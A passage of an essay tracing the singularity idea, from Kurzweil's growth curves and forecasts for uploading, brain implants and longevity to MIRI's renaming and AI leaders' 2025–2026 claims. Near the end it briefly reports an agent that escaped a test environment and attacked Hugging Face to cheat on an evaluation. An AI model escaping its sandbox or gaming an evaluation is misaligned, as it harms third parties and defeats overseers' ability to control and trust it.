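None of the parts of Kurzweil's account was new in 2005, as Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence and Sandberg's "Transcension" show. Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired*, described the book fairly in a comment printed at its front: Kurzweil had taken "all the strands of the Singularity meme circulating in the last decades" and united them in a single volume. Kurzweil's own contribution was to turn enhancement from a possible cause of the singularity into part of its definition, and to set a year for it.

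He also gave up the literal meaning of the word. In both 2001 and 2005, he wrote that growth would remain finite, with no mathematical discontinuity, and that the change would look like a rupture only to people who had not been enhanced. In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of computation, memory or anything else measurable. He considered hyperbolic growth in the book's appendix but rejected it because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the data fitted a double exponential, which has no mathematical singularity.

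### Objections to the curves

The chart that attracted the most criticism, "Countdown to Singularity", shows milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis gives how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly along a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, but only 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Kurzweil took the line as evidence that biology and technology belong to one accelerating process.

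The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen the events arbitrarily, using single points for vast early changes but giving recent inventions a point each. Kurzweil had anticipated this criticism. He wrote that the line did not depend on his selection, and printed a second chart that combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which the trend line was thicker but still clear.

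The fifteen lists are evidence against the charge that Kurzweil made up the pattern, but they are not fully independent. Most came from a collection by the physicist Theodore Modis, who also supplied exact dates for three of them, and two more are his own. All the authors also lived at about the same time. People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so the lists would share a bias toward recent events, and combining them would not remove it.

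Kelly, who had praised the book when it was published, made a deeper objection in 2006. He argued that because the chart measures time backwards from the present, it would show a singularity at whatever date someone drew it. In Kurzweil's numbers, life began about four billion years ago, and the next milestone came two billion years later, or half that time. The personal computer appeared about 28 years before the book, and the Web came 14 years later, again half. If each gap is half the time remaining until the present, infinitely many milestones fall in the years just before 2005. This is hyperbolic growth, like that of von Foerster's population equation, with a singularity in 2005. A historian in 1900 could have used steamships, railways and the telegraph to draw a similar line ending in 1900. The chart therefore can't support a date of 2045, and Kurzweil did not derive 2045 from it, but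 it does make the singularity look imminent to a reader who hasn't noticed how the axis works.

Modis drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same data. He had grouped 203 events from thirteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil reproduced as showing the same progression. In the 2002 paper that presented them, Modis fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. The two curves are nearly identical until the middle of the S, so the milestones alone can't show which man was right. Modis also warned that it might be a mistake to treat every milestone as equally important, a problem that affects his forecast as much as Kurzweil's.

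Kurzweil's general reply to arguments from S-curves was that innovation joins one curve to the next, so the whole series keeps rising. He accepted that every particular technology follows an S-curve, as does a rabbit population that multiplies in a new habitat until it runs out of food. But he thought the resources for continued innovation were practically unlimited, since each stage supplies better tools for the next, and he expected no physical limit on computing to matter before the twenty-second century. Computing had changed paradigm four times without slowing down, which is good evidence about the twentieth century but doesn't guarantee that the next change will come on schedule.

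They also don't show that other technologies behave in the same way. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* praises the book for awakening readers to exponential change but accuses Kurzweil of choosing examples that fit his law and omitting the many technologies that have broken it. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster now than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil claimed yearly doubling only for information technologies, so that part of his theory doesn't cover airliners. But in 2001 he said that the law applied "to all of technology", and transforming human bodies requires more than better information processing.

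The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Kurzweil and Moravec together for a public debate at Stanford in 2000. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he called their books a mixture of rubbish and good ideas that was very difficult to separate, because the two men were not stupid. In that remark he judged the books as a whole and did not identify a mistake in the curves. Kurzweil had already attributed such doubts to "scientist's pessimism". He wrote that experts are so absorbed in the difficulties of their current work that they forget how much better their tools will become.

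His best example was the human genome. In 1990, by his account, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that they could finish in fifteen years. The job would have taken 10,000 years at a constant speed, but between 13 and 14 if the speed doubled every year, and the project did finish ahead of schedule. The genome, however, had a known length, so anyone could calculate how much work remained, which nobody in 2005 could do for understanding a mind.

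## Kurzweil's forecasts of uploading and enhancement, and how they have fared

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2005, but most of his dates for changing human brains and bodies look less plausible. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) restates forecasts from his 1999 and 2005 books. The table compares the three books.

| Forecast | 1999 | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
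| Neural implants | Most people have them in the 2020s | Enhancement of memory and the senses begins in the 2020s | Simple interfaces affect daily life "during the coming decade" |
| Nanobots in the brain | Scanning of a whole brain by 2020 to 2025 | 2020s | 2030s |
| Link from the brain to computers | Fast direct connections by 2029 | Machine part of thinking predominates in the 2030s | Cortex connected to the cloud in the 2030s |
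| Uploading | People running as software outnumber biological people by 2099 | End of the 2030s | Early 2040s |
| Medicine adds a year of life per year | Life expectancy no longer a useful term by 2099 | Ageing slows dramatically in the 2010s | Around 2030, for "diligent people" |

*'Human' machines*, a review of the first book in The Christian Science Monitor, gives the 1999 dates for implants and scanning. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) quotes the 2024 promise to diligent people from a chapter heading. The technical term for what is promised is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life for every year that passes.

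Between his 2005 and 2024 books, Kurzweil pushed back his forecast for nanobots by about a decade and his forecast for uploading by only a few years. He kept the date of the singularity at 2045 but predicted a smaller increase in people's mental abilities. In 2005 he expected the machine part of people's minds to be billions of times more capable than the biological part by the 2040s. In 2024 he expected people to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, roughly a thousandth as much.

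In 2026 Kurzweil put longevity escape velocity at around 2032, as Gefen (2026) reported that July in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. That autumn, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* and Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, repeated his forecast that nanobots will enter the brain's capillaries and make people a million times more intelligent by 2045. Both articles draw on the 2024 book, and Orf quotes Kurzweil from an earlier *Guardian* interview, so neither adds a new forecast.

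### Copying a brain from inside

Moravec's surgeon opened the skull and worked inwards. Kurzweil's method leaves the skull closed:

1. Engineers build nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell.
2. Billions of them travel through the brain's capillaries and record the neurons and their connections at close range.
3. A computer combines the recordings into a description of one person's brain.
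4. The computer runs that description as a working program, with a virtual or artificial body.
5. A judge questions the upload and tries to tell it from the original. Kurzweil calls this a "Jane Smith" Turing test, after an imaginary subject.

Kurzweil estimated that an upload would need 10^19 calculations a second, the higher of his two estimates of the brain's computing power, and 10^18 bits of memory, or 125 petabytes. He thought 10^13 bits would be enough to match human abilities without copying an individual. The brain has about 10^14 connections, so the upload's memory allows 10,000 bits for each, while the smaller figure allows a tenth of a bit. A model with so little memory can't record each connection separately and has to describe repeating patterns instead. This is enough to imitate a brain region but not to preserve one person's memories.

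Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing needed for an upload by the early 2030s, but the price of computing has fallen more slowly than that requires. By his own figures in *The Singularity is Nearer*, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023, the last year in his price chart, as in 2005, after inflation. That is one doubling every sixteen months. Doubling every year, the pace he described in 2005, would have given a factor of about 260,000.

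Computers can already perform as many calculations per second as Kurzweil estimated an upload would need, though they cost far more than $1,000. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 simple operations a second, and in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 of them in one data centre. Together they exceed Kurzweil's estimate about tenfold. A brain simulation would use such chips less efficiently than AI training does, but the larger obstacle is that nobody has the brain scan that a simulation would need.

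Kurzweil also thought that copying a brain would in practice require understanding it. Someone has to know which details of a synapse carry memory, such as whether the positions of molecules matter or only their amounts. He expected that a simulation of human intelligence would pass the Turing test by 2029 and so confirm this knowledge. AI has since come close to passing by learning from text. A language model that passes would fulfil his forecast for AI without showing which molecular details an upload needs.

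The "Jane Smith" test has a similar weakness, because a good enough imitation would pass it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil's interest in the subject began with his father's death, and he is certain that his father will be back soon. The essay objects that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain or build an AI that could combine them into a perfect simulation of a person's conversation. A chatbot trained on a dead person's letters might convince a judge who knew the person slightly, but it would have the same gaps as the language model trained on a diary.

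Kurzweil had a better answer to the objection that a brain changes while the nanobots are scanning it. He argued that friends still recognize each other after days or weeks apart, even though both have changed, and that an upload combining brain states from a few minutes of someone's life would differ from that person by less than that.

### Brain maps and emulations so far

The largest complete wiring maps come from fruit flies. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A year later, a team including researchers at the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. To make such a map, researchers cut a dead animal's nervous system into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope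 and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used the female fly's map to build a simulation of the whole brain, also published in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when their total crosses a threshold. When the researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. It also reproduced parts of the circuit for grooming. But the simulated neurons all follow the same simple electrical rule and none of them learns, so the simulation cannot form memories. It is a useful model of some reflexes but falls well short of Zanichelli and colleagues' requirement that an emulation produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes.

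Researchers have mapped the wiring of only fragments of mammalian brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched videos, so they could compare wiring with function. The largest comparable map of human brain tissue, published in 2024, also covers about a cubic millimetre. A whole human brain has more than a million times that volume.

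Brain simulations can be much larger than brain maps if they don't have to copy a particular animal. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They generated its wiring from statistics about mouse brains, so it doesn't reproduce the brain or memories of any particular mouse.

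When a human brain could be mapped depends heavily on how fast the maps grow. The first complete wiring map, of a roundworm with 302 neurons, appeared in 1986. The male fly's map is about 550 times larger, which is nine doublings in 39 years, or one every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the fly, so mapping it would take another nineteen doublings. That would happen around 2106 at the average pace since 1986, or around 2044 if the maps doubled in size every year. Two maps are a poor basis for a trend, and most of the growth came after 2020, so the average may be too pessimistic. Even at the yearly doubling that Kurzweil favours, though, the first map of a human brain would be of a dead one and would come several years after his original date for uploading.

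### Understanding every region by 2025

The deadline for one of Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts has passed. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that within two decades people would have "a detailed understanding of how all the regions of the human brain work". The book came out in September 2005, so that period ended in September 2025. He said researchers already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. In his questions and answers about the book, he said it was "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

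The forecast was wrong. Although "detailed" is open to interpretation, the forecast covered "all the regions", and neuroscientists still argue about what some regions do. They do not have a complete wiring diagram for even one region of the human cortex, and a wiring diagram alone would not be enough to understand it. Forty years after the roundworm's wiring diagram was published, nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

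Kurzweil had based the forecast partly on scanners, whose resolution he said was doubling every year. At that rate, it would improve about a million-fold in twenty years. In 2005, ordinary MRI scanners could distinguish blocks of living brain about one millimetre on each side. In 2024, French researchers showed images from the most powerful MRI scanner for people, with details 0.2 millimetres across in slices one millimetre thick. Blocks of that size are 25 times smaller by volume than those of 2005. Electron microscopes show far more detail, but only in dead tissue.

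Kurzweil's forecast date had already moved by 2010, when Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* reported his view that reverse-engineering the brain well enough to simulate it might be "just two decades away", which meant 2030.

### Allen and Greaves on the "complexity brake"

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also founded the Allen Institute, argued in 2011 that Kurzweil's timetable for brain science would fail. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the case in *Technology Review*, in an article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

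1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. To understand the brain by 2045, scientists would have to speed up enormously, because they have barely begun.
4. They are more likely to slow down, since each discovery about the brain reveals more to explain.

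Allen and Greaves called the last point the "complexity brake". In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their explanation that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. A neuroscientist who understands one circuit may therefore have to start again with the next.

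They argued that duplicating a brain does not avoid the difficulty, and compared it to simulating a bird in flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also used this analogy.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument was that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the genome has to contain it. He calculated that the human genome, compressed to remove repetition, holds about 50 million bytes, and that about half of this concerns the brain. He argued that this is far too little to specify every circuit separately, so the brain must repeat a limited number of designs many times,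 and scientists need to understand only those designs.

The argument is partly right. Genes can't list the brain's connections individually, because 25 million bytes come to one bit for every 500,000 connections. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, especially when growing cells carry them out by interacting with one another. The argument also doesn't support the case for uploading. Kurzweil allowed 10^18 bits for one person's brain, five billion times as much information as in those 25 million bytes. Nearly all of it comes from growth and experience, and a scanner would have to read it connection by connection.

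On brain science, the record since 2011 favours Allen and Greaves. Kurzweil was right that measurement would speed up, as the fly maps show, but he expected working models to follow soon after the data, and mostly they haven't. The female fly's map also supports the idea of a brake. Researchers sorted its neurons into more than 8,400 types, over half of them new to science, with an average of only about sixteen neurons per type. Human brains are more repetitive, with some 3,000 types among billions of cells according to a 2023 atlas, which gives some support to Kurzweil's argument about repeated designs.

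Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up better than Allen and Greaves's. They thought it possible, but unlikely, that anyone would build an equivalent of human intelligence from scratch by 2045. Companies have come much closer that way than by either of the other two routes Allen and Greaves considered, so the complexity brake has held back uploading but not AI.

### Gradual replacement and the implants that exist

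Kurzweil considered a sudden scan and copy less important than a gradual transfer. In his 2005 account, nanobots would start helping with routine work, such as processing sensations and storing memories, in the 2020s. They would then take on skills, pattern recognition and logical analysis. As the machine part of a person's mind kept doubling in power, it would take over most of their thinking in the 2030s. People would have "effectively uploaded" themselves without noticing, with no separate "old Ray" and "new Ray". *The Singularity is Nearer* describes the machine part as extra layers added to the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet. These layers would be linked to the cloud and would allow far more abstract thought.

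But a large addition to a brain doesn't copy what is already in it. Suppose 99.9 per cent of someone's thinking takes place in the machine part, but their childhood memories are still stored only in the biological part. They lose those memories when the brain dies. To prevent this, the machine part would have to copy each memory first, which requires the same knowledge of synapses as the sudden scan. Moravec's surgeon tested every layer against its replacement before removing it, but Kurzweil's account has no such step.

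Kurzweil expected that in the 2020s most people would have implants to improve their senses, memory and creativity. Three years of the decade remain, and no healthy person can buy an implant that does any of these things. Existing implants restore abilities that people have lost. The most common are cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. More than a million deaf people use them, or about one in 8,000 of the world's population.

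The most advanced brain implants read a patient's attempts to move. Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and had twelve users by September 2025. The device lets paralysed people control a cursor by trying to move. It has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

Speech implants show the fastest progress. In 2023 surgeons at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of a man's brain. He had motor neurone disease and could no longer talk intelligibly. As he tries to speak, a computer identifies the sounds he intends and assembles them into words. The team reported in 2024 that the system got 97.5 per cent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. By 2025 he was averaging about 56 words a minute at home. Ordinary English conversation runs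 at around 160, so an implant may well allow speech at that speed within a few years.

This would be wonderful for patients, but it is not a step towards a larger mind, because the implant only carries out of the brain words that the man has already thought of. To extend the neocortex, a device would also have to send ideas into the brain in a form it could use. Nobody knows how the brain encodes an abstract idea, and a faster connection wouldn't solve that problem. In an interview that NAB Amplify summarized, Kurzweil cited the work with people who can't communicate as an early version of what he has in mind. He said that it needed to be faster, and expected this by the 2030s.

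Nanobots are further behind than implants. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, when desktop machines would build almost anything from cheap materials. He cited Robert Freitas's design for artificial red blood cells that would let someone sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours without breathing. Neither the cells nor the desktop machines have been built.

The closest thing to Kurzweil's nanobots so far has been tested only in mice. In November 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported electronic devices smaller than a cell that reach the brain through the blood. The researchers attached the devices to immune cells, which carried them to inflamed tissue, and powered them with light from outside the head. The devices stimulated nearby neurons without surgery, an important part of what Kurzweil described, but they can't steer themselves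 or record a neuron's activity, let alone map its connections. Two of Kurzweil's related forecasts are for the 2030s, so they can't be judged yet. In a 2019 talk reported in COSM's *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil we will merge with computers by 2045*, he said that collecting everything in a person's brain would require going inside it, and that this would be possible in the 2030s. Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013) reports his forecast that by the late 2030s everyone would use some conservative combination of nanobots and software to improve their memory and immune system.

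### A year of life for every year lived

Kurzweil's plan for living indefinitely has three stages, which he calls bridges. The first is a programme of diet, supplements and medical tests, meant to keep people alive until biotechnology is ready. The second is biotechnology, which Kurzweil expected to peak in the 2010s, when doctors would overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing. The third consists of nanobots and human-level AI.

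The medical advances Kurzweil called the second bridge did not arrive on time. Heart disease and cancer were the leading causes of death in the United States in 2005 and still are. US life expectancy at birth rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79 in 2024, a gain of about one month per calendar year. Longevity escape velocity requires a gain of roughly twelve months per year. Kurzweil predicts that people who look after themselves and can get new treatments early will reach it first, so the national average doesn't test his claim directly, but it gives an idea of how much faster medicine would have to advance by 2032.

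Kurzweil's argument for 2032 is that AI will speed up biology as computers sped up calculation. Programs could examine millions of molecules, find new drug targets and simulate treatments that researchers now test slowly in laboratories. Gefen reports that Kurzweil doesn't promise immortality, since people would still die of accidents, violence and infections. AI is already helping researchers find drug targets, but most work on ageing itself is still in cells, animals or small human trials, and much of it aims at particular diseases. Sarosiek adds that ageing involves not only molecular damage but also interactions between genes, environment and the body's own regulation. Researchers would also have to show that a treatment for old age works in people over many years, and faster computers can't shorten that time much.

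Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts have sometimes been more accurate than his critics' cautious ones. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. *The Six Epochs* records Kurzweil's reply that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, because researchers had already done this in mice by blocking a gene in fat cells. That treatment never reached the public. In 2021 American regulators did approve semaglutide for weight loss, though it works mainly by making people less hungry. If it counts as the drug they predicted, it came eight years after Kurzweil's latest date and 32 years before Watson's.

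### Scoring the 1999 predictions

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized two scorings of the forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also used the book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong listed 105 statements from the book's predictions about that year and recruited volunteers online to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Each volunteer received the list in random order. Thirty-four volunteers sent in 3,078 marks, and 24 of the volunteers marked every statement.

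In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong reported that volunteers had found more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 strongly wrong. An earlier panel had found his predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead. The volunteers chose themselves and came mostly from one online community, but that community had a strong interest in AI and no obvious reason to mark Kurzweil down.

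In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives 86 per cent. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3 per cent.

Scores can differ this much because many of the predictions are loosely worded. A reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the 2009 predictions, describes two ways this can happen. If Kurzweil expressed himself unclearly, assessors may have marked a prediction he never meant to make, and this lowers his score because most random predictions are false. If a prediction was vague, only a charitable reader would call it true, and Kurzweil naturally reads his own work charitably.

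IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives the example of Kurzweil telling an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant that people would carry small computers in place of large ones, it was hardly a forecast, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002 and some of the audience probably owned one.

Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observes that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, while his software forecasts were much better. Many of his software forecasts for 2019, such as translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the preceding few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extending existing trends alone. Some software arrived late. The Christian Science Monitor's review included a forecast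 that by 2009 someone could speak English on the telephone and a Japanese friend would hear Japanese in the speaker's own voice. Google introduced a phone that does this in August 2025.

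## Who spread the word, and what they meant by it, 2000 to 2026

After 2000, a research institute, an annual conference and a training company all put "Singularity" in their names and brought the word to people who had never read Vinge or joined an Extropian mailing list. Kurzweil was involved in all three, but he and the institute's staff meant different things by the word, and in 2013 the institute dropped it from its name. Leaders of AI companies began using the word again in 2025, and few of them include uploading or enhancement in its meaning.

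### The institute and the Summits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence because he expected it to be benevolent. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence would make a machine benevolent, and he turned to the problem of building one that was. The institute used "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, and it asked donors to help make the explosion safe.

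Kurzweil helped the institute launch the Singularity Summit in 2006, and the institute ran it until 2012. The Summit was the institute's best publicity, but it spread no single meaning of "singularity". *The Singularity Wars*, a February 2013 post by someone who had followed the institute since 2005, describes speakers who talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. The institute's own people sometimes spoke about the intelligence explosion and sometimes about rationality.

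At the 2012 Summit, Stuart Armstrong, who also organized the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, presented a study he had written with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. They examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, made from the 1950s onwards. According to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), many of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years away, whichever decade the prediction came from. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI by 2029, 24 years ahead, fits the pattern.

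The institute discussed uploading as a research question and did not offer it to supporters as a way to live forever. The same newsletter describes a reply by the institute's media director, Michael Anissimov, to the biologist P. Z. Myers, who had written that brain emulation could not work. Anissimov answered that Myers had ruled out only scanning a living brain with the technology of the day. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, gave a talk that autumn or winter on a safety question, whether untrustworthy brain emulations could help people make trustworthy ones.

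Kurzweil's place on the institute's board was less important than it looks. *The Singularity Wars* says he served in various capacities up to 2010. A commenter who had seen the board's minutes replied that for most of that time Kurzweil didn't know he was a member, because of a misunderstanding.

### Singularity University and the cover of *Time*

Kurzweil was much more active in Singularity University, which he and Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize, announced in 2009. The unaccredited school opened at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley and offered a ten-week graduate programme and shorter courses for executives. Its stated aim was to help leaders apply "exponential technologies" to humanity's "grand challenges".

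This was mostly business and technology advice. Of the five claims, the school taught acceleration, concentrating on the next few years. According to *The Singularity Wars*, it spent little time on the 2040s, when Kurzweil expected human life to change beyond recognition, and Yudkowsky called what it did "technoyay". A commenter objected that helping people benefit from accelerating technology fits Kurzweil's meaning of the word. That is a fair reply, since Kurzweil based his forecasts on acceleration. But graduates had begun to use the word as the name of the school, saying "I was at Singularity last week".

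*Time* presented a more dramatic version in February 2011, when it put Kurzweil's forecast on its cover with an article by Lev Grossman called "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Grossman admitted that "super-intelligent immortal cyborgs" would set off an "intellectual gag reflex" in many readers, but said the singularity was a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth. He also reported that life extension was the most discussed subject at the 2010 Summit after AI.

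The headline combined two of Kurzweil's forecasts that had different grounds. He had calculated 2045 from the price of computing, and he expected medicine to overcome ageing well before then. A reader who saw only the cover would have thought the singularity was the date when people would become immortal, which neither Ulam nor Good had described.

The promise of immortality also made it easy for critics to compare the singularity to religion. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and quoted the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the rapture for nerds". The comparison suits a promise that people will escape death, but it has little bearing on whether machines can design better machines, which was the institute's subject.

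### Why the institute changed its name

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit, and the Singularity Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) gave further reasons for the choice. Researchers had said in its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had advised a general name because an organization's work can change. The new name also suited a turn towards technical research after twelve years that the institute described as mainly "movement-building". Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a team working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with safe goals.

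The announcement didn't mention Kurzweil's theories, but the institute's staff had worried about them before the sale, when they asked supporters to suggest new names. One staff member said a potential donor had sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary did not discuss. The staff member thought that since the success of *The Singularity Is Near*, most people had taken the word to mean accelerating change.

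That is an impression supported by anecdotes from people who wanted a different meaning to win. Still, it shows how the word made trouble for them. An organization devoted to the intelligence explosion had to begin conversations by explaining that it was not defending Kurzweil's charts.

### The singularity according to AI companies

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that people were already past the event horizon, rather than forecasting the singularity for 2045. Other leaders made similar statements in 2026, though they disagreed about how far along the world was.

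| Speaker | Where people stand | What the speaker describes | Uploading or enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | "Past the event horizon" | Acceleration, superintelligence, early self-improvement | Brain interfaces, for those who want them |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | Already in it | Acceleration, machines surpassing people | Not in his description |
| Demis Hassabis, May and June 2026 | In its "foothills" | Acceleration, human-level AI | Not in his description |
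| Patrick and John Collison, August 2026 | In it since 1 January | Acceleration in business | None |
| Jack Clark, October 2026 | "Here" | Faster science, AI that helps to develop AI | Not in his definition |
| Altman, December 2026 | "On the eve" of it | Superintelligence, self-improvement, a limit on prediction | Nanobots, as a coming invention |

Altman has changed his mind about the timing, or at least his wording. In January 2025 he posted that he was "near the singularity; unclear which side". In July 2026, after the essay, he told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. By 6 December he was placing it in the future again, telling another podcast that humanity was on the eve of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached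 the Singularity* that Altman's essay never defines the term. Without a definition, no event between July and December could have shown which statement was right.

The essay does describe a mechanism, in which AI speeds up AI research. Altman thinks this may be the most significant use of advanced AI, and imagines doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, 10 or 120 times the present pace. He calls the current situation a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people still direct the work. He also describes loops that would extend Good's intelligence explosion to the economy, in which AI earns the money that pays for more computers, and robots build the factories that make more robots.

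But Altman expects the singularity to feel ordinary. He predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that each new wonder will soon become routine. He describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. No point on an exponential curve marks a threshold, which undermines his claim about the event horizon.

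In January 2026 Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", according to LaPresse (2026). He was speaking on a podcast with Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University. Musk chose the comparison because nothing can get out of a black hole, whereas Vinge had used it because nobody can see inside one. Altman's version relies on a third property, that a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. All three comparisons fit the physics, but each implies something different about the future.

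Musk also applies the word to quite small events. A few weeks later he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "the very early stages of the singularity". Fortune (2026) found agents there discussing how to automate Android phones, and one complaining about its human. In July he repeated that "We are in the Singularity" after an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

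Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the escape didn't prove a singularity had begun, because the models were pursuing a task people had set them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson wanted to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself. None of the five claims requires that, so he was in effect adding a sixth.

Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", which is easier to defend than a claim that the singularity has arrived. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had "debated" the line. In June he told an audience at Stanford that people would recognize the foothills ten years later. According to Stanford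 GSB (2026), he thought human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, a much larger change would then happen in about a decade.

### Clark's speech and the Stripe letter

The clearest definition came from Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who spoke to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as AI raising the pace of science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His argument runs as follows:

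1. For about fifty years most countries have employed more researchers and got less from each, because new ideas seem to have become harder to find.
2. AI systems can now do part of the researchers' work, most obviously in programming.
3. In 2026 they also supplied central ideas for long-standing problems in mathematics, helped to design viruses and drugs, and increasingly operated laboratory equipment.
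4. The same underlying technology did most of this, so progress should spread across the sciences.

The first step is close to Hanson's objection of 1998. Clark accepts it but answers that machines can do enough extra research to overcome it. That could be right, and the results in mathematics are strong evidence that AI can do original work. His figure from Anthropic is weaker evidence. The company's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years, but that doesn't measure how much they discover.

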